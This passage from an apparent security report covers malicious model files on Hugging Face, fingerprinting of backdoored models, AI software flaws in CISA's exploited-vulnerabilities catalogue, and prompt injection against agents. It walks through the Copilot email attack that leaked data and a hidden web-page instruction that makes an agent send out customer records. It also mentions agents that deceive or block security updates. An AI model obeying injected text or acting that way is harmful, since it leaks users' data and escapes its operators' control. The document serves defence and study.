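For each repository, ReversingLabs gave one hash for the PyTorch archive and one for the pickle file inside it. Recompressing the archive changes only the archive's hash, so defenders should unpack archives before comparing hashes. The address may now belong to an innocent user.

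Rapid7, another security company, examined a different set of malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face. The code in these files identified the victim's processor type, then downloaded and ran a matching program. One file fetched the program from the same Hugging Face account that held the models, so a firewall that allows downloads from Hugging Face would probably not have blocked it. Rapid7 published file hashes and the address of a server used in another version of the attack.

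The eight agencies write that malicious model files continue to reach popular sharing platforms without being flagged. They do not name any files, accounts or addresses, or the researchers who made the finding. A team that wants to check whether it has already downloaded a malicious model therefore needs the companies' lists.

Lists of dangerous functions also have gaps. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions that could run code but were missing from Picklescan's list. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (2026) proposes a detector, DynaHug, that learns how models built for a particular task normally behave when they run. It can then flag a file that behaves abnormally, even if the function it calls is not on a list.

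### Krawczyk and colleagues' review

In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues at Orange Innovation Poland, part of the telecoms group Orange, asked how threat intelligence should change to cover attacks on AI. They reviewed literature and databases but ran no experiments. Their four questions were how intelligence for AI differs from the conventional kind, which sources could supply it, how it would help security tools, and how to measure similarity between a known indicator and a new model or dataset.

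On the first question, they conclude that analysts must track new assets, such as training data, weights and the systems that run models, and new stages of attack, such as inserting a backdoor or stealing a model. They expect tools to help mainly by checking models against records of known malicious ones before deployment. After an incident, tools could also search for similar past cases and the fixes that worked.

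Of the sources they found, they rate MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature, but describe coverage of malicious model repositories as very limited. AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, displayed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. They also list 11 collections of prompt-injection examples assessed by the security company HiddenLayer, which considered four suitable for research, advised caution with two and did not recommend the other five. One of those five had 602,000 samples but no labels to separate attacks from harmless text.

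For AI, the paper proposes suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in datasets and modified training scripts as indicators. It suggests that future work might add unusual outputs and suspicious model updates. A security tool cannot use these categories as indicators because it needs a specific value to match. "Suspicious weights" does not specify which weights, or how far they must differ from which reference. The specific values in the paper come from companies, chiefly ReversingLabs and NSFOCUS.

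The NSFOCUS list shows why such values need checking. It includes four IP addresses connected with malicious models on Hugging Face. Two of them have no recorded attacks and belong to research and education networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea, so blocking them automatically might cut off legitimate researchers.

To recognise modified copies, Krawczyk and colleagues suggest several kinds of similarity hashing:

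- Fuzzy hashing scores partial matches between files.
- TLSH and LZJD, both from malware analysis, produce short digests that a program can compare quickly.
- Deep hashing first extracts features, such as weights, architecture or the way a model splits up text, and encodes them as a string of bits. Similar models should get strings that differ in few places.
- Semantic consistency hashing is a newer variant designed to keep the string stable when the input changes slightly.

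They recommend looking for both exact and similar matches and combining the scores from several methods. They write that this could detect previously unseen malicious models that resemble known ones. However, the support they cite comes from malware analysis and general research on hashing, not from tests on model weights.

### A fine-tuned copy of a backdoored model

Suppose investigators find a backdoor in a model and publish the hash of its file. Someone then fine-tunes the model briefly, perhaps to avoid detection or just to adapt it, and changes one weight in a thousand. The backdoor survives, but the new file no longer matches the published hash. The hash would still catch unmodified copies, which are common. Wang and colleagues found that about 1.2 million of 5.7 million files on Hugging Face, or 21%, were exact duplicates.

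One option for finding the modified copy is ssdeep, a well-known fuzzy hash. As *SIREN* (2025) explains, ssdeep divides a file into chunks at points that depend on its contents, hashes each chunk and joins the results. It then scores the similarity of two digests from 0 to 100. A digest covers at most 64 chunks, so with chunks of equal size each would contain

8,000,000,000 / 64 = 125 million weights,

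of which about 125,000 would have changed. Practically every chunk would get a new hash, and the score would be zero. According to *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding* (2018), modifying more than 70 bytes always reduces the score to zero. That is too strong, since 70 changes within one chunk would leave the others intact, but ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes much more widely. TLSH counts short byte patterns across the whole file, so it might tolerate scattered changes better. It might also match unrelated models whose weights have similar statistics, and Krawczyk and colleagues cite no test of either possibility.

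Methods that treat the file as a list of weights do better. Wang and colleagues define the bit distance between two models of the same shape as

D = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, wᵢ′),

where n is the number of weights and H counts the bits that differ between the two versions of weight i. In the example, even if all 16 bits of every changed weight were different, D would be only 0.001 × 16 = 0.016. Wang and colleagues treat models as members of one family if D is below 4, a rule that was right 93.5% of the time. A fine-tune that altered three bits in every weight would still match. Most changes within a family are in the low-order bits, which affect a number's value least.

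Bit distance, however, requires both sets of weights. To use it as an indicator, an agency would have to give defenders the backdoored model, which is much too large to be a practical indicator.

### Evidence for short fingerprints

Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, tested a digest computed from a network's weights. They divide the largest weights into segments and measure how lopsided and how sharply peaked the values in each segment are. They combine these measurements with a description of the network's layers into a 484-bit code. Two models count as a match if the distance between their codes is below 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. After they fine-tuned six image classifiers on a different set of pictures, every copy still matched its original, while an older method failed on all of them.

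The study used only eight small image networks, and the closest unrelated pair had a distance of about 0.35, not far above the threshold. The method also encrypts each code with a secret key, because an attacker who could calculate the code might adjust a copy until it no longer matched. A secret key is awkward for a public warning, because everyone who used the agency's digests would need it and an attacker could get it too.

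Tests on language models have also gone well. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports short fingerprints for six base models, based on how each model refuses requests. The fingerprints traced all 76 derived models to the right base, including models that had been compressed or merged with others. In April 2026, the networking company Cisco released a free tool that compares models through five measurements of their weights, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco reports that in a test on 111 pairs of models, the tool recognised every ordinary fine-tuned copy and made four errors, all on heavily rebuilt models, such as one cut from 12 layers to four.

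A suitable fingerprint would therefore probably match the fine-tuned copy in the example. STIX has standard labels for ssdeep and TLSH digests, but weight fingerprints would need a custom extension.

### Innocent relatives

A fingerprint match does not show that a model is malicious. Attackers can add a backdoor to a popular base model, so the backdoored model's fingerprint may also match the clean base and its harmless descendants. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 language models on Hugging Face that were fine-tuned from other models, 99.6% of the language models in their count.

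In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that three earlier methods, and their own measure of the overall size of the weights, gave high similarity scores to any two models with the same base. They therefore added a comparison of the main directions in the weights, which can detect differences in the amount of later training data and in the training method. They aimed to trace lineage, so their results do not show whether the comparison can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

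A defender needs to know whether a suspect model descends from the backdoored copy or only shares an ancestor with it. A similarity score between two models cannot settle this, because it is the same in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model from the same family to the comparison. The weight changes that lead from a parent to its different children usually point in unrelated directions, while those that lead from a child to its parent and to a sibling are more alike, because both begin by undoing the child's own training.

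Using this pattern, Li and colleagues correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child decisions. Telling parent-child pairs from siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the two types) of 82.4%. If a defender had 1,000 relatives of a backdoored model, ten of them its children and the rest its siblings, a test that was right 82.4% of the time for both types would find about eight of the children and wrongly flag about 174 siblings. This accuracy is good enough for deciding which models to examine first, but not for blocking models automatically.

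Chang and colleagues likewise treat a fingerprint match as evidence of shared lineage that needs confirmation from documents or the original weights. Even if a model is confirmed to descend from a backdoored one, later training may have removed the backdoor. If investigators know the trigger, it is a better lead than a fingerprint, especially if an attacker has trained the same backdoor into an unrelated base model. The two models' weights would then have no common history to detect.

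## AI software in the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

The eight-agency guidance advises organisations to scan and patch the libraries behind their AI systems, but does not name any. Each entry in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) identifies a product, a flaw in it that attackers have used, and a date by which US federal agencies must deal with the flaw. CISA started the catalogue in 2021, and since May 2025 it has added at least 13 flaws in software made for building or running AI systems.

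### How a flaw gets into the catalogue

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions:

- The flaw has a CVE identifier. CISA sponsors the CVE programme and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it, but vendors, open-source projects and research groups can also assign identifiers, each for an agreed range of products. A vendor may therefore be the one to decide whether a problem in its own software gets an identifier.
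- CISA has reliable evidence of exploitation, meaning that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, and so do attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract them. Scanning, security research and published demonstration code do not count.
- The affected organisation has something clear to do. Usually this means installing the vendor's update or, if the product can't be updated, taking it off the network.

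The catalogue binds only the civilian agencies of the US executive branch. National security systems and some systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies are exempt. CISA urges everyone else to use it too, and many companies load it into the software that tracks their patches. They need to reload old entries as well as new ones, because CISA edits entries after publishing them. According to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, which checks the catalogue every hour, CISA listed a flaw in Synology storage devices on 18 November 2026 and changed its ransomware field from "Unknown" to "Known" five days later.

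### Deadlines before and after June 2026

The deadlines come from binding operational directives (BODs), which are compulsory orders to federal agencies. BOD 22-01 created the catalogue in November 2021 and set much the same deadline for every recent flaw. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, gives the old rule as 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones. In practice the periods varied, and the first AI entry, in May 2025, allowed three weeks.

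On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced this directive, and an older one on internet-facing systems, with BOD 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) makes the deadline depend on four questions. Can outsiders reach the affected machine? Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control? CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency has to work out only the first for itself. Tenable summarises the 16 possible combinations as follows:

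| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for intruders | The flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Some other high-risk combinations, such as an unlisted flaw on an exposed machine that attackers can automate and that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several high-risk unlisted ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an internal machine |
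| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk conditions holds |

The first row may be too simple. Tenable writes that exposure and automation make no difference there, but the security newsletter ENKVA uses those two factors to explain the deadlines CISA set in June. CISA gave agencies three days to fix four flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet without logging in, and two weeks to fix one that required a login. The disagreement affects a listed flaw in Ray, a tool that spreads AI computing jobs over many machines. CISA judged in November 2025 that this flaw could give attackers total control but that the attack could not be automated, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*. An agency with Ray on an internal machine would have three days by Tenable's account and probably longer by ENKVA's, so it should check the directive's own table.

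CISA wanted agencies to concentrate on fewer flaws. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures that Tenable quotes. When CISA tried the new rules on one large agency's data, about 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA (2026) also gave AI as a reason to patch quickly, because it may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack on organisations that have not installed it.

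The check for intruders is new, and CISA's guidance on it sets tight deadlines. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes a schedule that starts when CISA lists a flaw. Within two hours, an agency should know whether the three-day rule applies. Within a day, it should save the contents of memory, which are lost when a machine is switched off, and then install critical patches. A report on the investigators' findings is due by the end of the third day. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the directive's full timelines, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules.

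### The entries for AI software

The 13 flaws affect six products. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen, has five. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from different companies, has four. Ray, GPUStack, MLflow and MONAI Label have one each. GPUStack manages the graphics processors that run models, MLflow keeps records of training experiments and finished models, and MONAI Label helps people annotate medical images for training.

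| Listed | Product and CVE | Type of flaw | First exploitation, where known | Deadline, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Missing authentication | – | 26 May 2025 |
| 25 March 2026 | Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | About 20 hours after disclosure | 8 April 2026 |
| By 11 May 2026 | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection | Days after disclosure | – |
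| 21 May 2026 | Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | Origin validation error | – | 4 June 2026 |
| 8 June 2026 | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | – | 22 June 2026 |
| 4 August 2026 | Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | – | – |
| By 28 October 2026 | Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | Cross-site request forgery, code injection | – | – |
| 9 November 2026 | GPUStack, CVE-2026-102895 | Improper authentication | – | 12 November 2026 |
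| 18 November 2026 | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217 | Unprotected alternate channel | – | – |
| 23 November 2026 | MONAI Label, CVE-2026-133968 | Path traversal | September 2026, before disclosure | – |
| 2026 | MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | Server-side request forgery | – | – |

The remaining two are another LiteLLM flaw and Langflow's CVE-2026-55255. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported the LiteLLM flaw in early September. The alert for the Langflow flaw came after BOD 26-04 took effect, and thenote.app's *CISA Adds Three Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog* summarises it.

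Published counts differ because their compilers differ on what counts as AI software. eSecurity Planet also discusses Kestra and Starlette under attacks on AI infrastructure, but Kestra schedules many kinds of automated work, and Starlette is a general framework for web services that many AI servers use. Two other doubtful cases are n8n, which automates office tasks with or without a model, and Marimo, a programming notebook popular with data scientists. Both appear in 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, whose total of 1,825 is higher than CISA's because it adds exploited flaws that CISA has not listed. The figure of 13 excludes all four products.

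At least 11 of the 13 entries date from 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in total that year up to 27 November, so AI software made up only about one in 30. That is still a large increase from 2025, when the Langflow entry in May was one of very few for AI software.

### Langflow CVE-2026-33017

The best-documented of these cases is Langflow's CVE-2026-33017. A copy of CISA's entry in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw under three classes: code injection, running outside text as program code, and missing authentication for an important function. Together, these let a stranger with no account run their own program on a Langflow server.

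The sequence was:

- 17 March 2026: the flaw became public.
- 18 March: attackers were reportedly exploiting it, about 20 hours after disclosure.
- 25 March: CISA added it to the catalogue.
- 8 April: federal agencies reached their deadline.

An agency that patched on the last permitted day could have been open to attack for three weeks after the first known exploitation. The new directive would have cut this to ten days, because three days from the listing is 28 March. The rule for unlisted flaws might have cut it further, because it does not require evidence of exploitation. If CISA had quickly rated the flaw as automatable and as giving attackers total control, and the three days had run from disclosure, an agency with an exposed server would have had to patch it by 20 March, about two days after the attacks began.

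The entry confirmed that the attacks were real, which helps a security team argue for an unplanned shutdown. It linked to Langflow's advisory and recorded that CISA knew of no use in ransomware campaigns. However, it contained no attacker's address, no file hash and no description of what intruders did once inside. An agency that now has three days to check a machine for intruders must get those details from the vendor or a security company.

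Langflow's May 2025 entry might have been more valuable than its March 2026 entry. GCVE lists the earlier flaw as missing authentication, which is also part of CVE-2026-33017. An operator who had responded in 2025 by installing the patch and taking Langflow off the public internet would have been much harder to reach ten months later. Keeping it off the public internet would have helped again in August. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that attackers without an account could run code on Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 by combining several of its functions. Three such flaws in 15 months are a good reason to treat Langflow as unsafe to expose to the internet, whatever its patch level.

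CISA added other entries even later. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) dates the attacks on MONAI Label to a 48-hour period that began on 8 September, when only the attackers knew of the flaw. CISA listed it 76 days later. A patching deadline cannot help while only attackers know of a flaw, but restricting who can connect to the server can.

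Because the catalogue records exploitation and many flaws go unexploited for months, a long delay before listing is not always a failure. The Ray flaw became public on 26 November 2025, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025). Two days later, CISA recorded demonstration code but no attacks in its rating, so the flaw did not yet qualify for the catalogue.

### Flaws in the software around the model

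All 11 flaws in the table are types that also occur in online shops and office software. Five involve injection, in which a program treats an attacker's input as a command. In CVE-2026-42208, LiteLLM looked up a customer's access key in a database to check it, and a specially written key could change the database query. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, writes that this let attackers read the database and possibly alter it. Four more flaws are failures to check who is making a request or where it comes from. The last two let an attacker write files outside the permitted folder (MONAI Label) or make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf (MLflow).

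None of the 11 flaws concerns what a model has learned or how it responds to a prompt. The two flaws outside the table are almost certainly in ordinary code too, because they affect Langflow and LiteLLM, which connect users to models but contain no trained model. Developers can fix flaws in ordinary code with a software update, so these flaws suit the catalogue.

They are still attacks on AI, and the damage can extend to the models. According to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*, a LiteLLM server stores the keys an organisation uses to pay for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. An intruder who steals them can run up bills or send requests in the organisation's name. On a MONAI Label server, an intruder with full control could change the annotations on medical images and so poison the next model trained on them, although The Hacker News does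 not report that anyone did.

Affected software can be hard to find because AI tools are often components of other products. *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a comparison site run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, links the LiteLLM database flaw to Red Hat's Lightspeed Core and at least two other products. A company that searches its purchase records for "LiteLLM" would miss those copies. The list of software components that the eight agencies recommend would help to find them.

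### A poisoned dataset

Attacks on what a model has learned do not easily meet any of CISA's three conditions. Carlini and colleagues described one example, the split-view attack, in which someone buys an expired domain and puts new images at addresses listed in a public dataset.

It is unclear what a CVE identifier would refer to. The curator's list has not changed, and the domain's new owner is free to publish pictures there. A numbering authority could more easily assign an identifier to a download tool's failure to check hashes, which is a flaw in a particular program.

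Evidence of exploitation would also be a problem, because CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code on someone's system, and a misleading picture is not code and is downloaded voluntarily by the victim. There would be no simple remedy either. A developer can delete the pictures in minutes, but a model already trained on them may keep what it learned, and retraining it can be very expensive. An agency could warn about such a campaign in an advisory, which does not have to meet the catalogue's conditions.

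### The Copilot flaw

CVE-2025-32711 was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed in June 2025 that an attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could read the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything.

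This flaw meets the catalogue's first criterion because Microsoft gave it a CVE identifier. It does not meet the second, evidence of exploitation, because Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by attackers. Customers also had nothing to install, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

Microsoft's repair of its own servers might not have kept the flaw out of the catalogue. On 23 November 2026 CISA listed a flaw in N-able's MailAssure, an email-filtering service, after N-able had reported that exploitation was confined to one server it hosted. The case suggests that CISA does not exclude a flaw merely because the vendor has repaired its hosted service, although some MailAssure customers may have had their own copies to update. Listing a flaw like Microsoft's would alert customers to check for stolen data, since a repair on Microsoft's servers does not recover anything that has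 already leaked.

It is also debatable whether an email containing hidden instructions for an AI assistant meets CISA's definition of exploitation. The instructions are in plain English, but the assistant acts on them much as a computer acts on code. CISA does not discuss this in its published criteria.

### Ray's disputed flaw

Ray has two easily confused flaws, and CISA's catalogue lists one of them, CVE-2025-62593. It endangers developers who run Ray on their own computers and visit a malicious website, because the site's code can send commands to Ray through the browser. To block such commands, Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, started with "Mozilla", but a web page can change that header. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw.

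The evidence of exploitation was not entirely clear. GajShield's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* cites the security company Bitsight's observation that RondoDox, a network of hijacked machines, tried to use the flaw. Its requests still had the "Mozilla" label, so Ray would probably have rejected them, though other attempts may have succeeded. CISA's rules allow a flaw to be listed after a failed attempt, so an entry in the catalogue does not always mean that somebody has suffered a break-in.

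The older flaw, CVE-2023-48022, is simpler and probably more dangerous. Anyone who can reach Ray's job-submission interface can run any program on the cluster. Anyscale, which makes Ray, disputes that this is a vulnerability. It argues that Ray's documentation tells users to run it only inside a strictly controlled network, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023).

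CIRCL's *CVE-2023-48022 (GCVE-0-2023-48022)* shows that Previdian, another catalogue of exploited flaws, confirmed in November 2025 that attackers had exploited this flaw in Anyscale's Ray software. Honeypots run by the non-profit Shadowserver were still recording attempts in July 2026, although some of this traffic may have been scanning. The same record marks the flaw as missing from CISA's catalogue, and 0dayNews' tracker, which mirrors that catalogue, has no entries for Anyscale.

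Listing the disputed flaw now seems compatible with CISA's published criteria. The flaw still has a CVE identifier despite Anyscale's objection, and the evidence of exploitation looks at least as good as for the Ray flaw already listed. The most likely obstacle is the requirement for a remedy, since Anyscale never issued a patch for behaviour it considers intended. But CISA accepts removal from the network as a remedy for products that cannot be updated, and Ray users have been able to require an access token since version 2.52.0.

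Updating Ray to version 2.52.0 fixes the listed flaw, but the operator must also turn on token authentication or block outside connections to protect against the disputed one. A team that works only from CISA's list could install the update, mark Ray as fixed and still leave its cluster open to anyone who can reach it.

### AI weaknesses in CVE and CWE

CISA can list only vulnerabilities that the CVE programme has identified, so how that programme treats AI affects the catalogue too. MITRE runs both CVE and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which classifies types of flaw rather than identifying individual ones. Both programmes have set up working groups on AI.

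CWE describes how models fail in more detail. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that mishandle inputs altered to fool them. In 2024 CWE added CWE-1426, for software that fails to check a generative model's output, and CWE-1427, for software that builds prompts from outside text without preventing the model from treating it as instructions. These classes let an analyst label a prompt-injection flaw more precisely than "injection", but they do not cover every attack in NIST's taxonomy.

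The Copilot case shows that prompt injection can receive a CVE identifier when it affects a particular product. Engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia argued in 2025 that models themselves should not receive identifiers, which belong to the applications and frameworks around them. An application decides which files a model may read and which tools it may use, and its developers can change those permissions. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and people can find almost unlimited numbers of prompts that mislead it. Giving each prompt an identifier would produce a very long list with no corrected versions to install.

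This argument is convincing for prompt injection, which developers cannot reliably eliminate from the model itself. It is weaker for a backdoored model that people download and run, because the fault is in a specific file, the applications that load it may have no defect, and the remedy is to delete the file. Without a shared identifier, users can search only for repository names and file hashes.

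The catalogue already includes sabotaged conventional software. In March 2025 attackers inserted malicious code into tj-actions and reviewdog, two sets of tools that developers use to automate their work. Both incidents received CVE identifiers, and CISA added both to the catalogue, although the tools' maintainers had not made a programming error of the usual kind. A numbering authority could likewise assign a CVE identifier to a sabotaged model. A model file that ran malicious code when loaded would also fit CISA's definition of exploitation, but a backdoor in the weights might not, because it runs no code.

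## Prompt injection and the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection, the type of flaw that let attackers read LiteLLM's database. Suppose a website looks up orders by surname and builds the database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, can turn a search for one surname into a request for every order. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with a blank and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the blank, so it can only treat the text as a surname to look for.

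Language models have no equivalent of the blank. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, made this argument in December 2025 as a technical director at NCSC-UK. An application joins its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text into one sequence of tokens, t₁ to tₙ. The model then estimates how likely each possible next token is:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ).

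Nothing in this calculation separates commands from data. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to give that text less authority, but the markers are tokens too, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow them. In David C's example, recruitment software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

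Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone without its privileges can trick it into using them on their behalf. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and limit those tools with ordinary software that the model cannot override. One simple rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of anyone whose text it reads. An assistant that reads emails from strangers could then use only the tools that a stranger may use. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

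### The six agencies' guidance

AI agents make the problem worse because they act on what they read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is a guidance sheet on agents, written with agencies from the other four Five Eyes countries. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. CISA sent its notice to the "Cybersecurity Advisories" mailing list, but the guidance sheet reports no attack and contains no indicators. It covers agents that organisations run themselves, not agents that attackers use against them.

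The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent acted under its own identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up. For example, a system may check an agent's permissions only at start-up and go on relying on the result after circumstances change.
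- Behaviour risks include agents that meet a goal in an unintended way, such as blocking security updates to keep a server running without interruption. The agencies also put deceptive behaviour and manipulation by attackers here.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent's invented answer can become another's input, and a tool can send hostile instructions back to the model that called it.
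- Accountability risks arise when several agents share a task and nobody can tell which one caused a mistake.

Prompt injection spans several of these categories. The injected text changes the agent's behaviour, but the damage depends on the agent's privileges, and poor logging may make the cause hard to find. A team that treats injection only as a behaviour problem could overlook access controls, which matter most if David C is right.

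The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices for developers, vendors and operators, and does not rank them. Its main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks at first, never give them broad access to sensitive data, and extend their independence in stages. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, with temporary credentials for important actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should not be able to change their own logs.

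Until security methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This advice is practical because operators can follow it without knowing why an agent misbehaved. A limit on database access, for example, works equally well whether the agent has read a hostile web page, misunderstood a request or made a mistake. Reversibility is less useful against theft, because an operator cannot recall a leaked file.

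A few of the recommended practices rely on language models themselves, such as having a second agent check new tasks against policy. An attacker might confuse the second agent too, so it should not be the only barrier. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026 for developers who train and test advanced agents, has a different focus. It defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action, so the term excludes prompt injection.

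### From a web page to a leaked record

Suppose a sales employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page. The agent can also read customer records and send requests to websites. Somebody has hidden an instruction on the page in white text on a white background. The table shows each step of the attack and where the agencies' recommendations could stop it.

| Step | Recommendation that could interrupt it | How the attack could still succeed |
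|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the page, and the hidden text enters the model's input | Clean all inputs and filter them for injected instructions | The filter does not recognise the wording |
| The model follows the hidden text and plans to look up a customer | Set a clear order of priority among instructions, and give outside sources less trust | The model obeys anyway |
| The agent calls the customer-record tool and receives a record | Grant the fewest permissions the task needs, and check them at every call | The check covers the agent's identity but not its current task |
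| The agent sends the record to the attacker's website | Require human approval for outgoing traffic, and use data loss prevention tuned to agents | A hurried reviewer approves the request |
| The attacker repeats the theft | Log every tool call, and flag actions that do not match the stated task | Nobody reads the alert in time |

The best place to stop this attack is the call to the customer-record tool. Summarizing a web page does not require customer records, so the agent should have no access to them during the task. The attack then fails even if the hidden text gets past the filter and the model follows it. An identity check alone would not help, because the agent is genuine and its credentials are valid.

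This protection makes the agent less useful. If the employee wanted to compare the supplier's prices with a customer's contract, the agent would need both the outside page and the private record. The agencies suggest separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. This is harder to build than a single agent with access to everything. The Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-32711, showed that office software faces the same danger from an email as from a web page.

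### Filters, training and separated designs

Companies that build filters and train models to resist injection argue that several imperfect layers of defence can make successful attacks rare, but they do not generally promise to stop every attack. Google uses layered defences in its office software. It also searches continuously for new attacks, partly by having specialist teams attack its own systems, and uses the findings to improve the defences.

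Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often models obey injections that people have put on websites. They took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the page's source code), the server's raw response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 runs by hand.

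| Model group | Obeyed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open models | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Models obeyed 3.9% of the injections when the page was plain text (small models reached 8%) but only 1.1% when it was HTML or a snapshot, probably because the markup shows that text is hidden or out of place. Stripping the HTML but keeping hidden text could therefore make an agent easier to fool, so developers should remove the hidden text first.

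The low rates are partly misleading. About a fifth of runs on HTML and a quarter of those on raw responses ended in errors, mostly because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, the model flagged the injection but followed it anyway. Even a 0.6% success rate could be worthwhile for an attacker, because at that rate about 60 of every 10,000 agents that visited a page would follow the injected instructions.

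These website authors had also written fixed texts without tuning them to a particular model. A determined attacker can keep adjusting the wording until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The two studies measured different things, and an organisation that holds valuable data should plan for attackers who adapt.

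Separated designs restrict what can happen if a model is fooled. David C points to early work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), describes a system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the outside text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks transfers that break the rules. In the sales example, the program would fetch the page, summarise it and display the result. The hidden text could not add a customer lookup, because the program was complete before any model read the page.

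CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set that includes handling email and making bank payments, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee that does not depend on recognising an attacker's wording. However, the guarantee covers only actions and the movement of data, so a hostile page could still make the agent's summary of it false. The design also works poorly when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, because the program cannot include steps that nobody has read yet.

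Filters can still make attacks harder. David C recommends techniques that mark outside text as data, but warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can always reword them, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. For an agent with access to private records, a separated design offers much stronger protection than any filter tested so far.

### Prompt injection on the public web

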